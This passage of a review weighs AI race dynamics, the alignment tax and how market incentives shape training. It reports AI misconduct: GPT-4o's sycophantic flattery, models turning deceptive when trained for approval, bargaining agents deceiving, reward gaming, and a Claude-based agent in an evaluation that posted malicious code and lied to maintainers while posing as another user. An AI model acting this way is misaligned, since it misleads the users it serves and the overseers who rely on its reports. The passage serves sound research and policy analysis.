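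The prize matters less when racing is less dangerous to begin with. If racing carries a 25% probability of catastrophe, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%. The prize then accounts for about 44% of the difference between racing and the common rule, compared with 65% in the original case. Both figures are averages, because the result depends on whether the prize or the externality is removed first. If the risk from racing is below about 12%, the externality and the companies' impatience are enough to make them race even without a prize.

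For simplicity, the model assumes that companies do not choose how much compute to use for safety and gain nothing from serving customers. A company that could choose would move the compute that serves its customers into safety research. So the model explains why companies would give safety researchers too little time, but not why they would give them too little compute.

### When danger stops a race

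The companies in that model fix their speed at the start, whereas real developers can watch their rivals and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety advances at a constant rate whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within what safety measures can handle. Once it goes beyond that point, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good, and the risk rises the further it goes.

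The firms can race or they can engage in *pacing*, which means holding capabilities back so that safety can keep up. The outcome depends on four quantities:

- *α* is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits.
- *β* is how strongly its rival's progress lowers them.
- *g* is the speed of safety progress, as a fraction of the fastest possible development.
- *λ* is the danger of racing, expressed as a single constant rate.

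| Size of the danger | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| *λ* below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing |
| *λ* between the two thresholds | Racing or pacing |
| *λ* above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing |

When the danger is small, a firm can guarantee itself more by racing than it would get if all firms paced themselves, so no firm can credibly promise to pace itself. But even the leader in a race gains by slowing for a while when the danger is large, and endless racing is then no longer an equilibrium.

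In the middle range, the firms can get stuck racing even though both would be better off pacing. In one example, *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1, and *λ* falls between them at 0.9. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 for racing, so it races. But both firms can pace without a government forcing them to if each expects the other to pace, and to race forever if either firm stops pacing.

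Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because the firms give up less growth by waiting for safety. Raising *g* to 0.9 in the example lowers the thresholds to 0.1 and 0.2. This is another reason to support alignment research, though a limited one, because a race can still happen even when safety progresses at close to the maximum speed of development. If safety starts too far behind, the leader keeps racing because waiting would mean giving up too much growth.

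The two models differ on whether great danger stops a race partly because they are built differently. Gan resets the strength of the prize whenever the assumed danger changes, so that the companies always race, while Fudenberg and Koh hold the rewards fixed and let the danger vary. Neither model shows how large the danger really is or how large executives believe it to be, which is what would restrain them.

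Secrecy has opposite effects in two models of AI competition. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing rivals' capabilities adds to the danger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to maintain a slower pace, because one firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. In some cases, the slower pace lasts only if firms discover cheating soon enough. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can use information about a close rival only to decide how much safety to give up, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can adjust their speed in response to a rival and so enforce restraint. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a role for outside evaluators who track what companies have built but not yet released.

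### A race with real players

Models describe what self-interested developers would do if they calculated correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and whoever was ahead at the end won a large prize.

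A player who won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out their earnings from the task. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices.

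The main result came from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, in which the rival's previous choice was the best predictor of a player's next one. For players who were level and had chosen Safe in the previous round, a rival's Unsafe choice in that round multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8. Being ahead or behind also mattered, but the evidence for this is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. After a player had chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, being ahead slightly increased the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again.

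Fernández Domingos and Han interpret the pattern as a fear of falling behind, but the rules offer a simpler explanation. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose risked nothing by choosing Unsafe and still earned more in each round. A real AI disaster would harm the losers too. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment did not measure how much less risk people would take without one. It still gives some support to the idea that developers rush when their rivals do.

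Role-playing exercises such as *Intelligence Rising*, in which people act as AI companies and governments, include the diplomacy that this experiment leaves out. Their designers must still choose how much winning is worth and how dangerous it is to rush, so the exercises cannot establish how strong the real incentives are.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, such as the earlier example of developers A and B, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that the race to build *superintelligence* (AI far more capable than people) is a *stag hunt* instead. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Both would rather share a stag, so each should hunt it if the other will, but chase rabbits if the other won't.

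In the essay's model, each side either builds superintelligence or pauses. Nothing changes if both pause. Winning the race with an AI under control is worth *W*, and losing to such an AI costs the same amount. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. Whoever wins loses control of its AI with probability *q*, and both sides then get the payoff *D*, which is disastrous. Suppose that *W* is 1, *D* is −9 and *q* is 20%. The expected payoffs, with A's first, are:

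| | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −2.6, −1 |
| A builds | −1, −2.6 | −1.8, −1.8 |

Developer A does best by making the same choice as developer B. If B pauses, A would rather pause too, because building alone is too dangerous. If B builds, A faces the danger even if it pauses, so it would rather build and have a chance of winning.

If *q* were 5%, building alone would be worth 0.5, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. It stops being one when *q* reaches *W*/(*W* − *D*), which is 10% in this example. If disaster were 99 times as bad as winning is good, that threshold would be 1%. Elon Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who both run AI companies, have publicly put the chance of disaster at 10% or more.

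Crossing the threshold makes an agreement possible, but still difficult. At *q* = 20%, A should pause only if it thinks B is at least 44% likely to pause, and at *q* = 11% that minimum rises to about 90%. The essay acknowledges that verification and assurance are the hard part. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom it quotes as an opponent, expects any early agreement to be extremely unstable because a country that fell months behind might never catch up.

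The payoffs are also disputable. One reader of the essay observed that leaders who expect superintelligence to cure ageing may value winning far more than the example assumes. The essay uses the same risk, *q*, whether one side builds or both do. A side that builds alone has more time to be careful, so its risk may be lower, which would make breaking an agreement more tempting.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion about states, which they say face a "trust dilemma". They argue that the beliefs that would lead the United States to race also imply that racing is extremely dangerous. One such belief is that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage.

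Developers may race even if it is against their interests. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares them to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can. Each horse might hold treasure or enemy soldiers, and the fact that other cities are pulling theirs in does not show that doing so is wise. If this is right, some of the "unsolved incentives" are mistaken beliefs about incentives. Persuading developers that haste is bad for them could then slow the race, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma the payoffs would have to change.

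### Developers' own stake in safety

A developer whose AI caused a catastrophe would suffer from it too. Ord argues in an unpublished paper, *AI races*, that companies are unlikely to end up with very low levels of safety because all of them have better options. For example, they could draw lots to decide who drops out, or enforce a narrower agreement to publish safety research.

Self-preservation limits recklessness, but the models of racing already include it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a disaster leaves the winner with nothing, yet teams still cut safety when capability counts for little. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a disaster ends both firms' profits, yet they still race when the danger is small enough. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), once the market exceeds a critical size, firms race to build *artificial general intelligence*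 (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, even though they expect to lose by achieving it. Staying out does not protect a firm from a disaster that its rivals cause.

A developer's own stake is also much smaller than everyone else's combined. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over the five years from late 2025. The experts thought developers and governments had the most responsibility for dealing with the risks, but that users and the general public were the most vulnerable to them. Competition between developers or states tied for the most severe risk. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations and governments took no further precautions. Catastrophic harm included financial losses above $100 billion, so the figure is not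 an estimate of the chance of extinction. When the experts assumed practical precautions, they still put five risks above 10%, but competition was not one of them.

### Technologies that were not races

Another objection is that being first may not matter much. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, written before GPT-5, gives the examples of electricity, cars and computers. Some pioneers became rich, but none came to rule the world, and every developed country now has all three technologies. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. On this view, most AI progress is more like that in aircraft, where a country two years behind has slightly worse planes.

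The post makes one exception, for AI that improves itself so quickly that a lead of a few months becomes overwhelming. But it argues that nobody would have time to correct such a system's goals as it grew, so neglecting alignment would be most dangerous in the same case where winning matters most. The author doubted that AI would improve itself this fast. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes the possibility more seriously, and suggests that the use of AI coding agents to build new AI is arguably an early stage of it.

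Removing the prize for being first would not solve the whole problem. In Gan's main example, it lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, but a common rule would halve the remaining risk, because each company still ignores most of the danger it creates for the others. The objection is stronger against people who cite the race as a reason to hurry. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that those who think racing serves a country's self-interest underestimate the risks, overestimate the benefits to the winner and neglect the alternatives. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States could provoke it into doing so by trying to win.

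## Does progress in alignment slow the race or feed it?

Researchers who defend narrow alignment hope to make it take so little time and money that even a developer in a race has hardly any reason to skip it. Some critics think success would only speed up the race.

### Lowering the alignment tax

Christiano (2020), in *Current work in AI alignment*, described the alignment tax as the cost of insisting on aligned systems. If a developer could earn 100 from an unaligned system and 80 from an aligned one, the tax would be 20. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Alignment tax* distinguishes two ways of dealing with this tax. One is to get developers to pay it, for example by persuading them or agreeing on a common rule. The other is to reduce it, by advancing the algorithms that are easiest to align or by making existing ones easier to align.

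Coordination has other uses too. Shah's summary of *AI alignment landscape* gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Concerns about publishing it gave researchers a chance to develop ways to detect machine-written text and to coordinate on when not to release models.

The forum contributors markovial and Dakara describe two extremes of the alignment tax. At the maximum tax, an aligned system would be useless, so a developer would have to choose between an unaligned AI and none at all. Nobody would have a reason to deploy an unaligned AI if there were no tax.

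The second case matters for the race because it doesn't depend on goodwill. Even a selfish developer would rather have a system that pursues the developer's goals than one that pursues its own. If alignment puts the developer at no disadvantage, it will choose the aligned system however close its rivals are. A small alignment tax still leaves some temptation to skip alignment, but it also makes a common rule easier to follow, so the two approaches support each other.

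### Alignment as a way to win

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that even developers who only want to win should spend heavily on alignment. He did not want China to reach AGI first, and he thought the main obstacle to deploying AGI could be an inability to align it. He argued that people would not accept a system with a 10% chance of destroying humanity, just as a drug regulator would not approve a medicine with a similar risk. He expected the response to AGI to be clumsy but very intense, as it was with covid, when society hardly seemed to be paying attention in February 2020 and America went into lockdown a few weeks later.

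Existing alignment methods depend on people judging what a model does, but people can't judge 100,000 lines of code too complicated for them to follow. A company that reached AGI first might therefore be unable to use it, because it could not show the system was safe. Aschenbrenner thought that even a 50% chance of this problem would make a convincing solution extremely valuable.

This gives developers a selfish reason to pay for alignment, but only for as much as the public demands. One reader replied that the market does not reward work on more speculative dangers. Another thought that good rules on deployment would be hard to write and good rules on development much harder, though the world would eventually need both. Aschenbrenner wondered whether companies would keep valuable alignment techniques secret from rivals, whose AI might also escape control.

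The critics can also use his argument. If the lack of a solution is holding back deployment, finding one removes that restraint. That is good if the solution works, but if it only looks convincing or deals with only some of the dangers, AI arrives sooner and is still unsafe.

### Better products, sooner

Critch, who warned that alignment techniques serve whoever has them, also holds that they almost always speed up AI development. Companies quickly use any new way of making an AI do what people want, both in their products and in their engineers' tools. He does not think all acceleration is harmful. He was glad that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, because this helped the public understand what AI could do. He also cites the argument that delay can be dangerous if computing power accumulates in the meantime, since a later AGI could suddenly use it all.

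*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) traces several routes from alignment work to faster AI progress. Alignment can make a model more useful, and a more useful model earns more money to train the next one. It can also help engineers build its successor and attract competitors, as when Google's parent company reportedly declared a "code red" after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Research into a model's inner workings sometimes suggests better designs. Warnings about powerful AI can make people want to build it, and concern about AI risk was part of the reason for founding OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Guest and colleagues suspect that these last two effects now add little, because many people are already trying to build more capable systems and AI's potential already gets plenty of attention.

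The best-known test case is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI as a step toward harder alignment problems, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. One critic called RLHF roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and estimated that ChatGPT's success had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of investment.

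Christiano replied that training on examples of good dialogue would have had a very similar effect. He thought ChatGPT impressed people so much because it was easy to use and because they had not noticed how good language models had become, which they would soon have discovered anyway. He guessed, "wildly" by his own account, that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

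The two estimates differ mainly in what they assume would have happened without RLHF, so nobody can check them directly. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* rejects the defence that others would soon have done the same work, arguing that advancing capabilities does much more harm than it may appear to.

How much lost time matters depends on how much alignment research must be done in sequence. *A note about differential technological development* supposes that alignment needs 25 years of sequential work, in which each idea builds on the last, and another 900 years' worth that many people could do at once. If AGI is 26 years away, a project that completes all 900 years' worth but brings AGI forward by two years is fatal, because it leaves only 24 years for sequential work that takes 25. On this view, a project can advance alignment more than capabilities and still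 do harm.

Christiano expects most of the effective safety work to come later, when researchers have nearly dangerous systems and can study their failures directly. If he is right, a year of safety work now is worth less than a year of it then, and whether developers slow down at that point matters most. He also compares withholding better alignment methods to lobbying against a better tax code to make the public resent taxes more.

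### The ditch of danger

Alignment research could also do harm without making any system more capable. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger points out that a badly aligned system is of little use, so nobody has much incentive to deploy it. As its alignment improves, it becomes useful and profitable before it becomes trustworthy. Krueger calls this stage the "ditch of danger", and Guest and colleagues call it the "dangerous valley".

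Alignment research that makes a system safer can still leave the public worse off, because a developer may gain from deploying the system at a level of risk where the public loses. Suppose that deploying a system is worth 1 to its developer, and that a catastrophe would cost the developer 10. The developer gains on average by deploying whenever the risk is below 10%. If the system is worth 2 to the public but a catastrophe would cost the public 1,000, the public gains on average only when the risk is below 0.2%. Research that cuts the risk from 20% to 5% would then lead the developer to release a system it would otherwise have withheld, exposing everyone to a 5% chance of catastrophe. Cutting the risk to 0.1% would leave both better off.

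Krueger's example is a system that would earn its developer a billion dollars but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With about eight billion people alive, each deployment would cause an average of 8,000 deaths, though the developer's own chance of dying is one in a million. Krueger said he would like to think he would refuse to deploy it, but that if such systems exist, "we're probably all going to die very quickly".

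The danger comes from repetition. If developers make 100,000 deployments like this, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%.

If each deployment carried a one-in-a-million risk, a million deployments would raise the total risk to about 63%. This assumes the risks are independent. If either all the systems had the same hidden flaw or none did, the total would stay close to one in a million. Real systems probably fall somewhere in between, because they share some methods but do different jobs in different places.

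AI may still be a long way from safe enough. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports Stuart Russell's view that safe AI is possible but that companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" before the risk matched what people accept from sources such as nuclear reactors. He does not expect them to do so without regulation.

Regulation would also change the effect of research that makes a system safe enough for its developer to deploy but not safe enough for the public. In the example, a licensing body that applied the public's threshold would refuse the system at 5% and approve it at 0.1%, so progress from 20% to 5% would do no harm. Guest and colleagues recommend licensing for this reason, along with better security to stop reckless people from stealing models. They expect such measures to address the problem well enough that public support for alignment work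 would be highly beneficial.

Krueger also dislikes the term "alignment tax", because it suggests that a developer can pay the tax and then have an aligned system. He argues that much of the burden comes from finding out whether a system is safe. A company may take weeks to discuss its results and decide what to do next, whereas an AI might need milliseconds, so keeping people involved will become a bigger disadvantage as AI gets faster.

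This weakens the argument about a zero alignment tax. Even if an aligned system cost no more to build than an unaligned one, developers might still be tempted to skip the checks needed to find out which one they had.

### Visible and hidden problems

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai (2025) applies similar reasoning to the choice of research topics. Company leaders and policymakers can see some safety problems, such as a chatbot that would help terrorists make biological weapons, and are unlikely to allow an AI's deployment until those problems are solved. But leaders may deploy an AI with unsolved problems that are too obscure or too hard to understand.

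Solving a visible problem therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to deal with the hidden ones. Dai concludes that such work does little to reduce existential risk and may increase it. Making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution. In a follow-up, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, Dai suggests it might be more effective to convince decision-makers that important problems they can't see probably exist.

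The argument also applies to people who campaign against building superintelligence. If they talk only about AI escaping human control, a breakthrough in alignment would take away their case for waiting, even though other serious problems remained.

Several readers doubted that leaders wait at all. One noted that the Pentagon had announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler. Dai replied that the argument would then apply to whichever problems do delay deployment. That makes the argument less useful as a guide, since researchers would have to know which problems those are. Another reader argued that if researchers stopped improving the document that describes how Anthropic's models should behave, Anthropic would release dangerous systems just as soon, with worse instructions.

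The same reader thought the best time to work on a problem may be once it is visible, because researchers can then run experiments on it. Christiano defends RLHF similarly, arguing that researchers needed to fix the basic problems before they could make much progress on harder ones. One critic of RLHF countered that it makes hidden problems worse. Christiano accepts that a model trained with RLHF can do things that look fine but are bad. However, researchers can still train models without RLHF to study those problems, and he expects developers to use RLHF in any case.

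In 2023 Microsoft released a version of its Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, that was blatantly misaligned, although existing techniques could apparently have made it less so. Guest and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's failure to use them may have been good for the world, because the episode made more people aware of alignment without causing much harm. A well-behaved chatbot might have given people false confidence about later systems, for which the same techniques might not be enough.

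### Spending safety on capability

GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* presents a hypothetical in which researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every relevant company and government. Why might the systems that companies deploy several years later be just as risky as before?

In a 2022 model by Robert Trager and four co-authors, progress in AI safety can fail to make a race any safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that people often take more risks when an activity becomes safer, which is called *risk compensation*. This usually cancels only part of the benefit of a safety measure such as a seatbelt, but companies in a race can cancel all of it by using the extra safety to build riskier systems that outperform their rivals'.

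Risk compensation can happen without a rival, as a simple example shows. Let *c* be the capability a developer chooses and *a* the quality of the alignment methods it can use. The developer gains *c* unless disaster strikes, which happens with probability *c*/*a*. Its expected gain is

*c*(1 − *c*/*a*).

The developer's expected gain rises until *c* = *a*/2 and then falls, so the developer chooses *c* = *a*/2, and the probability of disaster is one half. If researchers double *a*, the developer doubles *c*. This doubles the expected gain from *a*/4 to *a*/2 but leaves the probability of disaster at one half.

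Now suppose capability has a ceiling, *C*, because going beyond it would cost too much. Once *a*/2 exceeds *C*, the developer can't turn better alignment into more capability. The probability of disaster is then *C*/*a*, which falls as alignment improves.

In this version, a disaster costs the developer only what it would have gained. If a disaster also cost it an extra 1, perhaps in damages, it would build nothing until *a* rose above 1, and would then choose *c* = (*a* − 1)/2 up to the ceiling. With *C* = 1, the probability of disaster is:

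| Alignment quality, *a* | No extra loss | Extra loss of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% |

The developer with more to lose goes through the ditch of danger. Better alignment first persuades it to build, which raises the risk from zero to 33%, and lowers that risk only after the developer reaches the ceiling. The other developer reaches the ceiling earlier, so it benefits sooner. Modeling Cooperation draws a similar lesson from the full model, that safety improvements may help most when companies care little about safety, because they are already building the most capable systems they can.

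In the full model, a safety improvement can raise total risk only under restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. But the model leaves out the possibility that safety research raises the ceiling. If Critch is right that better alignment speeds up AI development, the ceiling will rise and some of the benefit of the safety improvement will be lost.

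### What decides between the two views

The more strongly developers respond to a reduction in danger, the more of its benefit they cancel. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* notes that in Fudenberg and Koh's model, low risk sustains perpetual racing, while high risk rules it out. Research that made racing itself less dangerous could therefore restart a race that developers had stopped out of fear.

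Developers may respond to each other as well as to the danger. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players' choices depended on their rival's previous behaviour and on who was ahead, not on risk preferences alone. If developers behave the same way, better alignment may not make them much more reckless. But a short online game about money is weak evidence about AI companies.

Whether alignment research reduces risk also depends on whether developers would have held back without it. In the game from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, two sides that trust each other enough will pause when building carries a 20% risk of losing control, while two that don't will both build. If researchers cut that risk to 5%, each side does better by building, whatever the other does. The research therefore lowers the risk from 20% to 5% for the distrustful pair, but raises it from zero to 5% for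 the pair that would have paused.

Recent failures suggest that companies have not always shown much restraint. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who supports a pause in AI development, discussed three of them in a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira. A version of ChatGPT flattered users to a dangerous degree, Grok praised Hitler, and Grok later let people make sexualised images of others. Casper said that by the end of 2023 researchers already understood the causes well enough to prevent all three.

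If companies release products with visible problems, solving those problems is unlikely to bring the release forward much, which weakens Dai's argument. But these cases also weaken the hope that developers will use alignment methods once they take few resources to use. Casper himself wants to halt research on aligning superintelligence with its creators' goals.

How developers treat consumer chatbots may be a poor guide to how they will treat systems that could kill millions of people. Christiano has predicted delays of three to six months if the risks look significant but subtle, and of one to two years in a typical scenario in which AI goes badly. These delays would give researchers time, but they would also give developers an incentive to declare alignment solved too early.

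The argument that alignment research is counterproductive is strongest when leaders are holding back a dangerous system and an incomplete solution could persuade them to release it. It is weaker when they would release the system anyway. It is weakest for research that exposes danger, such as independent audits or deliberately building small misaligned models to study, because this research can give leaders a reason to wait.

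## Do market incentives change what AI models are trained to do?

Some critics think competition affects what developers align their models with, as well as how much alignment work they pay for. That would make it harder for researchers to treat alignment as a separate technical problem. A company earns money when people buy its product, keep using it and rate it highly, and it can train its model to increase any of these. The model may then become more commercially successful while getting worse at doing what its users would want on reflection.

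Market incentives could change what AI models are trained to do in three ways. A developer might optimise a model directly for sales or approval. It might consider its customers when deciding which behaviours to encourage and which faults to tolerate. Or the money for alignment research might go mostly to problems that paying customers care about.

### Training for sales, votes and engagement

In *Moloch's Bargain*, the most direct test of the first route, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience in three simulated markets. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from real candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles.

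The audience was another language model, GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 people with different biographies. Each read two messages about the same product, candidate or event, wrote their thoughts and picked one. In *rejection fine-tuning*, El and Zou kept the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before it, and trained the model to imitate both. In *text feedback*, they also trained the model to predict the audience's thoughts.

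They then had each trained model compete against its untrained version on new items, while GPT-4o checked the messages for false or harmful content. These are the results for text feedback. A model that gained nothing from training would win 50% of its contests.

| Task and model | Contests won | Type of falsehood | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
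| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also looked for populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behaviour in the posts. Across both models and both training methods, the problems became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Both exceptions were for disinformation in Llama's social media posts.

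Many of the falsehoods were small. An untrained model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the case's material. After training with text feedback, the pitch included the phrase "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description did not mention silicone. A post about a bombing in Quetta reported 80 deaths, while the news article reported at least 78.

The paper's headline figures make the effects sound larger than they were. Its summary reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. The first figure means that a trained model won 56.3% of its contests with its untrained version, and the second means about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The figures also come from different training methods, since rejection fine-tuning produced the 6.3-point gain but only a 5.7% rise in deception, while text feedback produced a 5.9-point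 gain and the 14% rise. The summary's election figures also combine results from two models.

The models did not always win by deceiving their audience. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's sales pitches were misleading 57% more often, but they won only 50.1% of the time. Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation. The experiment shows that training on an audience's approval often makes a model less truthful, but it doesn't show that lying generally helps a model win.

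El and Zou tested whether real people would react like the simulated shoppers. In 925 comparisons, people preferred the trained Llama's product description to the untrained one's 520 times, or 56.2%, very close to the result in the simulation. But they only said which description made them more likely to buy. Real customers could find out that the case wasn't silicone, return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication.

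The results also depended on how the researchers described the audience. When they replaced the biographies with details such as age, education and income, misrepresentation still rose by an average of 18% and populism by 19%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by about 6%. Simulated audiences could become more realistic if people let AI assistants do their shopping, because many buyers would then be language models too.

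Other experiments have found deception when AI agents trade or compete. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports strategic deception among bargaining agents and warns that it could occur in real markets when developers train agents to maximise financial gain. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents competing in a bidding game usually deceived even when their instructions did not mention deception. Explicit permission to deceive increased deception but did not help them win. In bidding over several turns, one group of strong models won 80% of the time without that permission and 66% with it. This suggests that competition may discourage constant lying without rewarding complete honesty.

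### The flattering chatbot

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. The model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, a model writes answers and receives scores from several *reward signals*, which measure things such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also made other changes, including to how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened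 the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

Changes that are harmless separately can do harm together. Suppose a user describes a risky plan, and the model can give a frank answer or a flattering one. The main signal gives the frank answer 8 points and the flattering one 5, while users' ratings give them 4 and 9. If users' ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the frank answer scores 8 − 4*w* and the flattering one 5 + 4*w*, so flattery scores higher once *w* is above 37.5%. If *w* starts at zero, one change that raises it by 20 percentage points would do no harm, but two such changes would make the model flatter people.

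The model's results on OpenAI's behaviour tests looked good, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the new version with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial was a poor check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the training had rewarded. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response. It later described that decision as "the wrong call".

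OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it had concluded from user feedback and other signals that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to test for sycophancy and to block future releases that had similar problems, even if users liked the model.

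OpenAI does not mention revenue as a motive, and a company that only wanted to help people might also collect their ratings. But the episode shows that training on approval can override what a developer says it wants, since OpenAI's guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. According to *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, former OpenAI employee Ryan Lowe thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong.

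OpenAI's earlier choice of tests also mattered. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, while OpenAI had used its tests for deception and false statements more to track progress than to block releases. Developers also decide what customers can train their models to do. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model for their election task, the company's service rejected the job. They found no comparable limits on training models for sales or social media engagement.

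### Chasing a score with nothing to sell

Christiano gave a series of public lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he began by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person would be to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

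According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), his explanation is that training rewards an AI for getting a high score, not for helping people, and that AI systems are learning to game the grading. He gave an example from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. To complete a challenge, an agent running on Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a website where programmers share software. When the people who maintained the software got in its way, the agent lied to them and posed as another user to persuade them that its request was reasonable.

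This can happen without a commercial motive. The CoastRunners agent that never finished its race came from a research experiment, and OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) attributed its behaviour to a badly specified reward. A charity or a government laboratory with no competitors could make the same mistake, because any score it used would be an imperfect measure of what it wanted.

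The two problems need different remedies. Better incentives could lead a company to choose a better goal, but would not ensure that its model learned it. With better training methods, the model could pursue the company's goal more faithfully even if that goal was a bad one, as in Korinek and Balwit's social network example.

Competition can make the training problem more dangerous even though it doesn't create it. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), Christiano estimated the risk of a takeover in the next year as closer to 10% than to 1%. He thought it would be significantly higher if developers went at full speed, taking no precautions that slowed them down. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

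Christiano expects fixing the ways models cheat and building better graders to help for the next few generations of models. But he does not think any single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. A company that makes today's products behave well may still be unprepared for superintelligence.

### Product development in disguise?

Companies have a clear reason to pay for research that improves their current products. Smart and colleagues quote a critic who argues that, because of financial incentives, "alignment work often turns into product development in disguise" and does little to reduce long-term harm.

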